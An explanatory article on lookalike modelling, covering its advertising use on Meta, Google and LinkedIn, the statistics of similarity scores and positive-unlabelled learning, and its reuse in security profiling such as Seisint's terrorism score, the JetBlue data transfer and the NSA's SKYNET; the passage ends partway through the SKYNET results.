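# Lookalike modelling: from advertising to security, and when resemblance is evidence of who someone is

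## What lookalike modelling is

Lookalike modelling ranks people by how closely their data resemble the data of known members of a group. Given a list of a shop's past customers, for example, it ranks everyone else, with the people most like those customers at the top. The method developed in advertising, where companies use it to find new buyers. Security and fraud agencies have used it to look for suspects.

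Researchers often call lookalike modelling "audience expansion". *Exploring 360-Degree View of Customers for Lookalike Modeling* (2023), a paper on customers of the Japanese online company Rakuten, describes the task as finding users who resemble "seed users" and are likely to do what the advertiser wants. The seeds can be buyers of a product, subscribers to a website or loyal customers. *Learning to Expand Audience via Meta Hybrid Experts and Critics* (2021) lists Google, LinkedIn, Pinterest, the Chinese payments company Ant Financial and the messaging app WeChat among those that had used the technique.

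### One shop's campaign

Suppose an online shop in the United States has 10,000 past customers and wants more like them. It uploads its customer list to Meta, the company that runs Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Audiences Overview*, the list can include email addresses, phone numbers, names, dates of birth, gender and locations. Meta matches the entries to its users' accounts. The matched customers form the seed list, the known members from which the model learns.

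The model then compares everyone else with the seed list using features, which are recorded facts about a person. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) lists browsing history, clicks and search words among the usual features. From the features, the model computes a score for each user that rises with the user's resemblance to the seed list, typically by learning what separates seed members from a random sample of users.

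The shop then chooses a threshold, the score above which a person goes on the list. On Meta it does this by asking for a percentage of a country's users. Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads Lookalike Audiences* (2013, since updated), a guide for advertisers, puts the closest 1% in the United States at 2.8 million people. That figure stays the same whether the shop uploads 500 customers or 10,000. Meta leaves existing customers out of the new audience. The shop doesn't receive the names, only an identification number for the audience, which it attaches to its ad.

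A larger seed list is not always better. In its developer guide, Meta advises advertisers to make the list as large as possible, but Loomer reports a recommendation of 1,000 to 5,000 people and warns that people on a broad list may have few close similarities. This shop might do better with its 3,000 most frequent buyers than with all 10,000.

*Off-Policy Evaluation of Probabilistic Identity Data in Lookalike Modeling* (Cotta, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-step loop that runs once the ad is running. The system collects the ads people saw and the purchases that followed, learns to tell buyers from random users, ranks those who have not bought by their similarity to the buyers, and bids to show ads to those ranked highest. New buyers are added to the list of buyers, and the loop starts again.

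Their paper also gives an estimate of how much the amount of data matters. All four authors worked at Drawbridge, a company that inferred which cookies (small files that identify a browser) and phone identifiers probably belonged to the same person. A model that pooled the data for each inferred person produced a purchase rate about 70% higher than a model that treated every identifier separately. Where an identifier had little data of its own, the gain was 4 to 32 times. Cotta and colleagues did not run a live trial. They estimated these figures by reweighting the records of past campaigns to approximate what the new model would have done, and Drawbridge had an interest in the result. Still, it is easy to believe that pooling helps, because a model with data from only one page visit has very little to compare.

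### From mailing lists to Facebook, and after

Companies were ranking likely buyers long before social media. *Data Mining for Direct Marketing* (Ling and Li, 1998) describes banks, insurers and retailers that used data to choose whom to contact in campaigns where about 1% of recipients responded. A company of that period could score only the names it already held or could buy. Facebook held records on a large share of the population and could show an ad to any of those people.

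In autumn 2012 Facebook let advertisers upload customer lists and show ads to exactly those people, a product it called Custom Audiences. On 19 March 2013 it announced Lookalike Audiences, which used the uploaded list as a seed for finding similar people. The Next Web's *Facebook announces Lookalike Audiences* (2013) reported that an advertiser could choose "Similarity", the closest 1% of a country, or "Greater reach", the closest 5%. A year later, according to The Next Web's *Facebook expands Lookalike Audiences* (2014), Facebook also began to accept visitors to a company's website, users of its app and people connected to its Facebook Page as seeds.

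The early evidence that lookalike modelling worked came from advertisers. Jon Loomer's *Facebook Lookalike Audiences* relayed a travel site's report of 70% lower costs per action (a purchase, sign-up or other goal of the campaign). The Next Web stayed cautious until it saw raw numbers. That was sensible, because cost per action counts everybody who buys after seeing an ad, including those who would have bought anyway.

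Google withdrew a similar product, called similar audiences. Google (2022) gave advertisers six months' notice that it would stop generating the lists in May 2023 and remove them from all campaigns that August. It cited people's expectations of privacy and the need for tools that did not rely on third-party cookies, which let one company follow a browser across other companies' sites. LinkedIn discontinued its lookalike audiences on 29 February 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *LinkedIn to sunset lookalike audiences*.

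Google and LinkedIn withdrew the advertiser's fixed list but kept ranking strangers by their resemblance to past buyers. Google moved advertisers to automated tools that search for likely buyers without a fixed list, and its *What's new* (2023) records that it switched some video campaigns over automatically. In the same year it introduced a new lookalike product inside Demand Gen, one of its campaign types. LinkedIn directed its customers to "predictive audiences", which it said help to "identify buyers most likely to act", as quoted in destinationCRM's *LinkedIn Ends Lookalike Audiences*.

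### What Meta and Google offer in 2026

As documented, Meta's product looks much as it did in 2013. According to Meta's developer guide *Lookalike Audiences*, updated in June 2026, an advertiser needs a seed list of at least 100 people and can choose anything from the closest 1% to the closest 20% of a country. Meta refreshes the audience every three days while a campaign is using it. If the people on the seed list share a gender or location, the lookalikes may not.

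The limit has become much less strict. Meta's *Advantage Targeting* lists some twenty campaign goals, including online purchases, app installs and store visits, for which Meta turns on expansion beyond the lookalike list. Advertisers can see this setting but cannot change it, so a shop that asks Meta for sales can no longer restrict its ads to the closest 1%. For other supported goals, Meta's *Advantage lookalike* says expansion is on by default but advertisers can opt out. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* describes a broader option, also on by default for new campaigns with standard settings, that keeps only location, minimum age, language and the advertiser's exclusion lists fixed.

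Jon Loomer's *Lookalike Audiences* follows this change from an optional checkbox in 2021 to the end of 2025, when Meta treated the list as only a suggestion for nine common goals. Loomer doubts that the suggestion has much effect. Nobody outside Meta can measure its effect for lookalikes, but he found no noticeable difference where he could check, with age, gender and customer lists. He describes Meta's automatic targeting as "like one big lookalike audience now", which seems about right, since it also uses past buyers to find people likely to buy.

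Google offers lookalike segments covering 2.5%, 5% or 10% of users in the target location, according to its *Use Lookalike segments in Demand Gen campaigns as a Targeting Constraint*. The seed list must contain more than 100 people whom Google can match to active users. In March 2026 these sizes became suggestions rather than limits in Demand Gen campaigns, as PPC Land's *Google quietly strips lookalikes hard targeting control in Demand Gen* had reported a few weeks earlier. Advertisers can opt out and keep the old limits. The sizes are still strict in video brand campaigns, according to PPC Land's *Google video campaigns gain the lookalike reach controls Demand Gen lost*, published in September 2026.

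The strict version is easier to reason about because its list has a clear boundary, and it is the version that carries over to other fields.

### Counting hits and misses

In this example, 20 of 1,000 platform users would buy from the shop if they saw its ad. We assume we know which 20, though nobody could in practice. Their status is that they belong to this group of buyers, which the platform does not directly observe. The threshold selects the 50 users with the highest scores, because the top 1% would be only ten people, too few for useful counts.

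| | Would buy | Would not buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold (sees the ad) | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Score below the threshold | 14 | 936 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the status (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Precision is the share of people above the threshold who have the status (6 of 50, or 12%). Recall is the share of all buyers who are above the threshold (6 of 20, or 30%). The false positive rate is the share of non-buyers who are above the threshold (44 of 980, or about 4.5%).

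Readers often confuse the false positive rate with the share of the list that is wrong. Both count the 44 non-buyers on the list. The false positive rate divides them by all 980 non-buyers, which gives 4.5% and makes the model seem careful. The share of the list that is wrong is 88%, because the list has only 50 people.

Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the model classifies correctly, is not a useful measure here. The model gets 942 right, or 94.2%, but a model that predicted nobody would buy would get 980 right and identify no buyers. Ling and Li made this point in 1998 about direct marketing when only about 1% of people respond.

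Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the shop lowered it to include 200 people, it might find 12 of the 20 buyers. Recall would double to 60%, but precision would fall to 6% and the false positive rate would rise to about 19%. Google's three sizes involve the same tradeoff. According to its help page, the broad one may include people less similar to the seed list.

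The shop can fill in only the top row of the table. It sees how many of the 50 bought, but it never learns about the 14 buyers below the threshold, because they never saw the ad. A real campaign therefore gives an estimate of precision but almost no information about recall, unless the advertiser also pays to show the ad to some people with low scores.

### Why advertisers tolerate error

If 2% of all users would buy, as before, and the closest 1% buy six times as often, then 12% of that group buy and 88% do not. The model is wrong, in the ordinary sense of the word, about nearly nine in ten of them.

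Suppose it costs the shop 50 cents to reach one person, and each sale brings in $10 of profit before advertising. (Both numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters to the argument.) If the shop shows the ad to 1,000 users at random, it spends $500, makes 20 sales and loses $300. If it spends the same amount on 1,000 people from the slice, it makes 120 sales and comes out $700 ahead, even though $440 of its spending went on the 880 people who did not buy.

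The general rule is short. With *p* for the chance that a person buys, *m* for the profit on a sale and *c* for the cost of reaching one person, an ad pays on average when

*p* × *m* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *m*.

Here *c* / *m* is 5%, so the shop could be wrong about 94 people in every 100 and still make money. Each sale leaves $9.50 after the cost of its own ad, enough to cover the ads shown to 19 people who didn't buy. This calculation slightly overstates the campaign's profit, because some of the 120 buyers would have bought without the ad and their purchases shouldn't be counted.

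Missing buyers also costs the shop little. If the slice is 1% of users, and they buy at six times the average rate, it contains 6% of all buyers. The other 94% never see the ad. The shop may lose some sales, but it can try to reach those buyers next month with a wider slice.

The mistake also does very little harm to the person who sees the ad. They see an ad for something they do not want, but nobody investigates them or turns them down for anything. The list does not have to be right about any particular person, because the shop pays to reach a thousand people and counts the total sales.

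### What a high score shows

A place in the closest 1% is relative. Meta would return about 2.8 million Americans even if the shop had uploaded 10,000 random people as its "customers", because some people are always closest. A high rank alone therefore doesn't show that the resemblance is strong or that it has anything to do with buying. The rank matters to the shop because people in the closest 1% buy at 12% instead of 2%, which the shop learns by running the ad and counting purchases.

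A person's score also depends on how other people behave. *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that concerns a more detailed kind of personal model but also applies here. A system may classify someone as a woman because she clicks on things that women typically click on. If other women change their habits and she does not, the system may start to treat her as a man.

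Advertising platforms already restrict some lookalike audiences as too revealing. In September 2025 Meta began to block custom and lookalike audiences that suggest a health condition, such as diabetes, or a person's finances, such as a high income. Google bars lookalike segments from Demand Gen campaigns in 21 sensitive categories. Many people on a list of diabetics' lookalikes would not have diabetes, but being on the list would suggest that they might, which is more serious than getting an unwanted ad for shoes.

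An agency that ranks people by their likeness to known fraudsters or known militants also gets a list with a cutoff. It cannot use sales to decide where the cutoff belongs, and it has to decide what to do about each person on the list. To do that, it needs to know what a high score shows about the person who has it, which the shop could ignore.

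## How a similarity score is computed

A high score can mean different things about a person depending on how the model computes it. The simplest method measures each person's distance from the average seed member. Another trains a classifier to tell seed members from everyone else. Large platforms such as Pinterest and WeChat first compress each person's history into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and then compute a distance or train a classifier on those numbers.

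### Distance from the average seed

To compare people, a model first needs to write each person as a list of numbers, one for each feature. Peng, Liu and Shen (2023), in *Finding Lookalike Customers for E-Commerce Marketing*, do this for Walmart's customers by counting each customer's orders in every product category. They compare two customers, *a* and *b*, by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

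The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For order counts, the result runs from 0 (no categories in common) to 1 (the same proportions in every category). Someone with 2 orders of shoes and 1 of toys therefore has a similarity of 1 to someone with 20 of shoes and 10 of toys.

The model can then average all the seeds into a single point, the centroid, and rank people by their similarity to it. This is fast and easy to explain, but the centroid may not resemble any of the seeds. Suppose half of a shop's seeds are runners, each with ten orders of running gear, and the other half are parents, each with ten orders of baby clothes. The centroid has five orders of each. A customer with one order of each has a similarity of 1 to the centroid and goes to the top of the ranking. A runner with ten orders of running gear scores only 0.71, even though they are identical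 to half of the seeds.

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System*, raise the same objection to averaging. Their system, RALM, finds new readers for articles on WeChat, using people who have already clicked on an article as seeds. It sorts up to 3 million seeds into 20 clusters and compares each user with two weighted averages of the clusters. One average is the same for every user, and the other gives more weight to the clusters that resemble the user. The second comparison makes up 70% of the score.

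In the shop example, this would raise the runner's score to about 0.91 if the tailored average consisted entirely of runners. The customer with one order of each would still score 1, because both clusters resemble that customer equally. The weighting raises the scores of people who resemble some of the seeds, but it doesn't remove people who fall between the clusters.

### Training a classifier

The centroid also treats every feature alike. If all the seeds buy toothpaste, then buying toothpaste brings a person closer to the centroid, even though nearly everybody buys it. A classifier avoids this problem because it learns from seeds and non-seeds together. The usual starting point is logistic regression, which computes

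score(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

Here *x* stands for a person's features, and the weights *w* set how much each feature raises or lowers the score. Training adjusts the weights so that seeds score as high as possible and the other users in the training data score as low as possible. Toothpaste gets a weight near zero because it does not help separate the groups.

The seeds are the positive examples, but the choice of negative examples is less obvious. Some platforms use people who saw the ad and did not click, although a new campaign has few or none of them, as Carvalhaes (2023) points out in *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation*. A random sample of users is a simpler choice.

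Classifiers do badly with short seed lists because they overfit, learning accidental patterns in the list, such as a town where several seeds happen to live. WeChat's engineers measured the effect of list size in *Learning to Expand Audience via Meta Hybrid Experts and Critics*, using advertising data from Tencent, which owns WeChat. They used AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of the real audience above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression reached 0.68 on campaigns with more than 4,000 seeds but only 0.59 on smaller ones.

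To fix this, they trained one general model on many past campaigns and then adjusted it to each new seed list. This raised the AUC on the smaller campaigns to 0.72. In a week of live testing, it also raised the conversion rate, the share of people who did what the campaign wanted, by 15.4% for advertisements and 7.9% for videos. They describe the neural network they used for comparison in two conflicting ways, once as trained from scratch for each campaign and once as already trained on past campaigns. The gain is more impressive if that network was also trained on past campaigns.

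### Learned embeddings

A neural network can learn a list of numbers that describes each person better than raw order counts do. WeChat's RALM starts from features such as age, location, interests, searches and the accounts a person follows. It trains a network to predict which of millions of articles, videos and other items a user will choose. To make these predictions, the network compresses the features into 128 numbers, called the user's embedding. Users with similar interests end up with similar embeddings.

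Pinterest also trained a single embedding model for its whole site. For each advertiser, it then built a compact summary of the seed list from the seeds' embeddings and scored other users against it. Learning the embeddings is slow but happens in advance, so a new advertiser needs only a summary. Combining this score with a separate classifier for each advertiser gave Pinterest its best results for seed lists of every size.

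Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the reading records of almost 3 million WeChat users. Precision in the top ten is roughly the share of the ten highest-ranked articles that the user read.

| Method | AUC | Precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.525 | 8.1% |
| Yahoo's mixture of similarity and regression | 0.551 | 10.2% |
| Embeddings, with all seeds averaged | 0.584 | 11.1% |
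| Neural network in the style of YouTube's | 0.590 | 12.2% |
| Embeddings, with seeds weighted for each user (RALM) | 0.601 | 13.0% |

Even the plain average did better than logistic regression once it used embeddings. The numbers used to describe a person seem to have mattered more here than how the model averaged the seeds. None of the methods is accurate about individuals, since an AUC of 0.6 is not far above guessing, though Liu and colleagues used only a few features to run the comparison quickly. When WeChat tested RALM on live users in late 2018, the number of articles they saw rose by 9.1% and the click rate by 1.1%. A small improvement in ranking can be worth having on a service with billions of page views a day.

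Newer systems have added language models. *Lookalike Audience Expansion* (Munne, Rahman and Matsumoto, 2025) describes one in which a model such as GPT-4 Turbo reads a sample of each shopper's purchases and reviews and writes a profile of up to 100 words. A second model converts the profile into numbers, which the system combines with a network linking shoppers to products and to other shoppers with similar tastes. It then picks the users closest to each seed, so it doesn't need a centroid.

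For purchases of books on Amazon, its best version had 49% precision and 70% recall, compared with 36% and 54% for logistic regression. Munne and colleagues also ran their own versions of Pinterest's method and of the WeChat model trained on past campaigns, and both had about 45% precision and 65% recall. The ranking was similar for films, electronics and car products. Performance fell when the seed list had fewer than 300 people, so lookalike modelling with language models still needs a decent seed list.

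Nobody can read an embedding directly, so the system may report that two people are close without showing which behaviour makes them so. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting each embedding into a few recognisable habits, such as those of a dog lover or a new parent, and using a language model to name them. An advertiser can then search for people by description, without a seed list. In a test on 100,000 invented shoppers, the method recovered most of the 75 habits the researchers had assigned among them.

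### Positive-unlabelled learning

A classifier that uses a random sample of users as its negative examples learns from some wrong labels, because the sample will include people who would buy from the shop but are not on its list of past customers. Positive-unlabelled learning deals with this situation, in which some people are known members and the status of everyone else is unknown.

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gives the standard result. It uses a database of proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. Biologists could list thousands of these proteins, but nobody kept a list of proteins without this role. The only available comparison was a general protein database, which included some proteins that belonged in the specialized one.

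The result assumes that everybody on the seed list is a member. It also assumes that the seeds are a random draw from all members, so every member has the same chance, *c*, of being on the list, whatever their features. This chance is also the share of members who are on the list.

Now take people with a particular set of features, *x*. Since only members can be on the list, being on the list is the same as being a member and on the list:

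P(in seed list | *x*) = P(member and in seed list | *x*)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first:

P(in seed list | *x*) = P(member | *x*) × P(in seed list | member, *x*)

By the random-draw assumption, the last term is *c* for every *x*. So

P(in seed list | *x*) = *c* × P(member | *x*)

A classifier that separates seeds from everyone else estimates the left-hand side. Dividing its output by *c* gives the probability of membership.

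Suppose a population of a million people includes 10,000 members, and 200 of them, drawn at random, are on the seed list. Then *c* is 200 / 10,000, or 0.02. Suppose also that 10,000 people share a certain set of features, for which the classifier's output is 0.001. About ten of them are on the seed list. Since the list contains 2% of all members, about 500 of the 10,000 are members, or 5%. The formula gives the same answer, because 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05. If we know that a person is not on the list, the chance of membership is slightly lower, at 490 out of 9,990, or 4.9%.

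In this example, even a person whose features made membership certain would get an output of only 0.02, because only one member in 50 is on the list. Reading the output as a probability of membership would therefore understate that probability by a factor of 50. Ordinary logistic regression doesn't fit this situation well, since its curve rises towards 1. Jaskie, Elkan and Spanias changed the formula in *A Modified Logistic Regression for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* so that training also finds the maximum output. On simulated data, their version did better than the older methods in 78 of 81 set-ups.

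Elkan and Noto tested their method on 2,453 known members of the protein database and 4,906 other records. They had already checked the other records by hand and found 348 more members. A classifier trained on all the correct labels was 96.0% accurate. One trained on only the known members and the unlabelled records, using the correction for *c*, was 95.0% accurate. A more elaborate version, which counted each unlabelled record as partly a member and partly a non-member, reached 95.7%.

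This is very close to the ideal, but the task was easy. About 88% of the members in the data were already on the list, and the classifier trained on all the labels could separate members from non-members almost perfectly. A shop's list may hold only a few per cent of its potential buyers, whose features overlap heavily with everyone else's. The random draw is also a strong assumption, and most data of this kind violates it, according to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018).

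### Ranking without probabilities

Dividing every output by the same number keeps them in the same order. The table shows three people and three possible values of *c*, each of which fits a seed list of 200.

| | Classifier output | If *c* = 0.5 (400 members) | If *c* = 0.02 (10,000 members) | If *c* = 0.001 (200,000 members) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.001 | 0.2% | 5% | 100% |
| Person B | 0.0004 | 0.08% | 2% | 40% |
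| Person C | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 10% |

A comes first and C last in every column, so a shop that wants only the people most likely to buy doesn't need to know *c*. But A's chance of being a member could be anything from 0.2% to 100%, and the classifier's output is the same in each case. To choose between the columns, we need to know how many members there are, and usually nobody knows that.

Elkan and Noto suggest estimating *c* by setting aside some known members, running the classifier on them and averaging its outputs. If these people's features leave no doubt that they are members, each output should equal *c*, and so should the average. For the proteins, their estimates were within 0.15% of the best figure they could get from the true labels.

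The method fails when features leave a lot of doubt about who is a member, as they do for shoppers. Suppose the true value of *c* is 0.02, but nobody's features make membership more than 5% likely. A's output is then at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The estimate of *c* is the average output over the known members, so it can't be higher than 0.001 either, which is at least 20 times too small. Dividing A's output by this estimate gives a probability of 100% or more for someone whose real chance is 5%.

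Jaskie and colleagues state the extra assumption that would prevent this, namely that the region where the seeds are densest contains only members. They also explain that the data can't settle the matter, because a short list of members who are easy to tell apart from everyone else can look exactly like a nearly complete list of members who are hard to tell apart. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside knowledge, such as a survey of how many people have the status.

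Advertising platforms face another obstacle, because the advertiser supplies the seeds while the platform draws the comparison group from its own users. Elkan and Noto point out that the base rate cannot be recovered from two separate samples like these, even if the seeds are a random draw.

The platform also decides how many users to sample. In WeChat's tests, the training data had 10 or 20 non-seeds for each seed. With 10 per seed, the average output is about 1 in 11, however rare members are in the population. An output of 0.5 then means that the person's features are ten times as common among the seeds as among users in general. If the seeds are a random draw from all members, the person is ten times as likely as average to be a member. That is a 1% chance if the base rate is 0.1% and a 20% chance if it is 2%, though the person's place in the ranking is the same in both cases.

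### Closeness to the seeds and probability of membership

The same reasoning shows why the people closest to the seeds may not be the likeliest members. If the seeds are a random draw, then

P(member | *x*) = base rate × (how common *x* is among seeds / how common *x* is in the population)

The fraction is similar to the likelihood ratio, which compares members with non-members instead of with the whole population. Closeness to the seeds depends only on the numerator, so it ignores how common the features are among everyone else.

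Suppose that 2% of a population would buy from a shop. One type of shopper makes up 30% of the seeds and 30% of the population. Another type makes up 5% of the seeds but only 0.5% of the population. A method based on closeness would rank the common type higher because it is much more typical of the seeds. But the rare type has a 20% chance of buying, while the common type has only the average 2% chance.

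A classifier can go wrong in the opposite direction, by giving its highest scores to people unlike any of the seeds, which is Carvalhaes's objection to the usual approach. Suppose the seeds place about five orders a year and the sampled users about one. Logistic regression learns to score people higher the more they order, even beyond five orders. A person with 200 orders, perhaps a reseller, gets the highest score, although nobody on the seed list is remotely similar. This person might be an excellent customer, but the model has no data about people like that, and the high score comes only from the shape of the curve.

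To get a score that measures closeness, Carvalhaes uses artificial users as negative examples instead of sampling real ones, and spreads them evenly over the whole range of possible features. This makes the denominator the same everywhere, so the classifier's output depends only on how densely the seeds are packed around a person. The method is therefore a form of density estimation. The score peaks in the middle of the seeds and falls quickly on every side.

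The test used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, in place of real users. Carvalhaes first arranged all the images on a two-dimensional map that puts similar images next to each other. Carvalhaes then trained a classifier with 250 images of one digit as the seed list and 250 artificial points as the negative examples, and the classifier picked the 7,000 highest-scoring images. Over 30 runs for each digit, precision averaged 90% and recall 93%. The lowest precision was 82%, for the digit 5. When an ordinary classifier was trained to tell 8s from 0s, most of its top 7,000 images were not 8s.

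That comparison is unfair to ordinary classifiers, because a platform would sample its negative examples from all the other digits, not only the 0s. The digits also suit the new method unusually well. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, and the map had already gathered most of those images into a cluster before the classifier received any seeds. Buyers, by contrast, may be 2% of users and scattered among people who look just like them. The experiment shows the method can recover a cluster from a sample of it. Carvalhaes did not test the method on advertising data, so we don't know whether it would find more buyers.

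A company can compute both kinds of score from the same embeddings. Ant Group does so for its payment app Alipay, as Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*. The model learns to match a person's past payments and app use with a written description of what that person did next. To find people similar to a few seeds, the system adjusts a short text query until its embedding is close to the seeds' embeddings. It then selects every user whose cosine similarity to the query is above a threshold, typically 0.5. Unlike Meta's closest 1%, this list has no fixed size and can be empty.

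For advertising and risk control (the financial industry's term for work such as catching fraud), Ant Group instead trains a simple classifier on the embeddings, using examples whose status it knows. Dou and colleagues found that giving the model more than 60 days of history or data on more than 30 million users barely improved accuracy. They tested the classifiers on 50 datasets, covering uses from marketing to risk control, but published only the averages. A model could have a good average because it predicted purchases accurately, even if it were poor at finding fraud.

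## From consumer databases to lists of suspects

Ant Group uses the same customer data to choose whom to advertise to and to look for fraud. In the United States, a company that sold consumer records offered them to security agencies within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The projects that followed reused commercial data, but the two best documented ones did not learn from a seed list the way an advertiser's model does. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Israeli intelligence used that method in later work, mostly on data from their own surveillance.

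### Seisint's terrorism score

Seisint, a data company in Florida, sold insurers, debt collectors, law firms and police forces access to records on Americans. According to a magazine profile (Shnayerson, 2004), its founder, Hank Asher, spent tens of millions of dollars buying public and commercial files and joining them. Two days after the September 11 attacks, Asher stayed up all night writing a program to search the files for people like the hijackers. The next day he ran it on 450 million individuals, far more than the population of the United States, as the files also covered people long dead.

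The program treated a non-resident Muslim as a possible suspect if their phone bills, utility bills and driving licence began only in the last year or two, but not a Muslim who had lived in one city for ten years and been on the voting register throughout. CBS News' *Privacy Backers Eye Matrix's Power* lists further factors from a Seisint presentation, including age, gender, ethnicity, credit history, pilot licences, links to addresses that other suspects had used, and data from investigations.

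Seisint called the result the High Terrorist Factor. About 120,000 people scored above zero, and 419 scored very high. The company gave the 120,000 names to the FBI, the Secret Service, the immigration service and Florida's state police.

Asher chose the warning signs himself, with the hijackers in mind, so this was not quite lookalike modelling, in which a model learns from examples. But the reasoning was the same. A Justice Department adviser wrote that the score captured characteristics of the 11 September attackers and, when applied to others, found people who "may have similar motives". The similarity of motive was a guess based on records of where people lived and when their bills began.

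Seisint offered its top 80 names as evidence that the score worked. Five were hijackers, 45 were people investigators were, or might have been, already looking at, and the FBI did not know the other 30. But Asher told Shnayerson that only one name on the list, Marwan al-Shehhi, also appeared on the passenger lists of the hijacked planes.

Neither version is a good test. Asher wrote the rules after the attacks, and a Seisint executive said the score depended on intelligence data fed into the software for the demonstration, so it isn't surprising that it picked out people under investigation.

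The 30 unknown people would have been the best test of the score, but Seisint reported only "several arrests within one week" and "scores of other arrests", without details. Arrests were also weak evidence that the score worked. Within two months of the attacks the government had detained more than 1,200 people, many of them Arab or South Asian immigrants with expired visas. A system that gave recently arrived Muslims higher scores would lead officers to some people with expired visas, whether or not it could find terrorists.

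Asher believed that nobody went to jail on the score alone. Phil Ramer, the head of intelligence at Florida's state police, called the list a useful starting point for some investigations and said officers went back to find out how each person had got onto it.

The score then helped Seisint win the contract for MATRIX, a $12 million federally funded system that let police in several states search their own records together with Seisint's. In May 2003 the Justice Department cited the "terrorism quotient" among its reasons for approving the company as sole data contractor. Officials later insisted that they had left the score out of the finished system, but the Associated Press found no record of that decision in the thousands of pages of documents it obtained.

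Ramer said that the score was too specific to 11 September for everyday use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later concluded that MATRIX did not engage in data mining, according to Nextgov's *DHS clarifies its controversial MATRIX pilot* (2006). By then the system had closed because its federal money ran out in April 2005.

### Torch Concepts and JetBlue's passengers

After the September 11 attacks, Torch Concepts, a small company in Alabama, approached the US Defense Department with a proposal to predict which visitors to military bases might be dangerous. The army wanted a test, for which Torch needed a large national database. The DHS Privacy Office's *Report to the Public on Events Surrounding jetBlue Data Transfer* (2004) describes the search for one. Several federal agencies gave Torch no data, and American Airlines and Delta refused. Torch then asked members of Congress for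 help, and in July 2002 an employee of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wrote to JetBlue asking it to share passenger data with the Defense Department.

JetBlue agreed, and in September its contractor Acxiom sent Torch five million booking records on more than 1.5 million passengers. Acxiom sold data to marketers and, according to passengers who later sued, held information on almost 80% of the US population. Amon (2005) assumed that figure was true for the ruling in *In re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation*. A month later Torch bought more data from Acxiom and joined it to the bookings. For about 40% of the passengers, Torch now had income, occupation, social security number, number of children, vehicles, years at their address, and whether they owned or rented their home.

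Torch reversed the advertiser's approach by sorting ordinary passengers into groups and planning to treat anyone who fitted none of them as a risk. *Homeland Security* (2003), a set of Torch Concepts conference slides, reports two main groups, one of young, middle-income home owners who had moved recently and one of older, richer home owners who had stayed longer at one address. It also reports a group with anomalous records, which the company put down to error, fraud or mischief.

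The slides conclude that known airline terrorists "appear readily distinguishable" from normal JetBlue passengers, and that the best features for separating them were social security number, length of residence, income and home ownership. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because there have been very few airline terrorists. JetBlue's customers at the time also mostly flew within New York State or from New York to Florida and the West Coast, so almost any unusual person would stand out from them. Both normal groups were home owners, which made any passenger who rented unusual. Torch described the demographic data as "not security quality".

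The project never got beyond a test. DHS investigators found no evidence that Torch or the Defense Department had shared the results with the TSA, and Torch said it had destroyed the JetBlue data. The transfer became known in September 2003, after members of the public found the slides online, which included one traveller's addresses and social security numbers. JetBlue's chief executive admitted the company had broken its own privacy policy.

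The TSA continued to use consumer data in early tests of Secure Flight, a passenger-screening programme that it halted in 2006 and later introduced in a reworked form. The agency combined records of everyone who flew within the US in June 2004 with data from Acxiom and two other consumer database companies, according to eWeek's *Government Admits Privacy Errors*.

### SKYNET

In 2012 NSA analysts tried something much closer to what advertisers do. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces their slides, dated 5 June 2012. The analysts began with the phones of seven couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and looked for other phones that "behave similarly". They searched all the phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million.

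The analysts computed the model's 80 features from phone metadata, which records a phone's activity and location but not the content of its calls. One feature was the number of different cell towers a phone had used, which was higher for the couriers' phones than for a typical Pakistani phone because couriers travel more. The analysts wanted to find "different people using phones in similar ways", so they did not trace calls outward from the known couriers. A person could therefore get a high score without having been in contact with a suspect.

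They tested the model by hiding each of the seven phones in turn, training on the other six, and checking how the hidden phone ranked against random Pakistani phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier, the same shortcut advertisers take with a random sample of users. This does little harm here because couriers are so rare.

The analysts first ranked phones by their closeness to the couriers' centroid. They then tried a random forest, a classifier that builds many decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions about the features), each from a different random part of the data, and combines their votes. Finally, they added more seeds. The table gives all their results, with the false positive rate measured at the threshold where the model misses half of the couriers. "Tasked" phones are those the NSA was already targeting.

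| Seeds | Method | Features | False positive rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked phones in top 500 | Tasked phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random guessing | None | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Known couriers | Centroid | All | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Centroid | Outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
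| Known couriers plus phones from reports | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The centroid did badly, and with only the "outgoing" features, presumably those describing calls and messages a phone sends, it was hardly better than guessing. The analysts had seen better results in earlier experiments, but performance became "much worse" once they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region. The earlier model may partly have been separating local phones from foreign ones.

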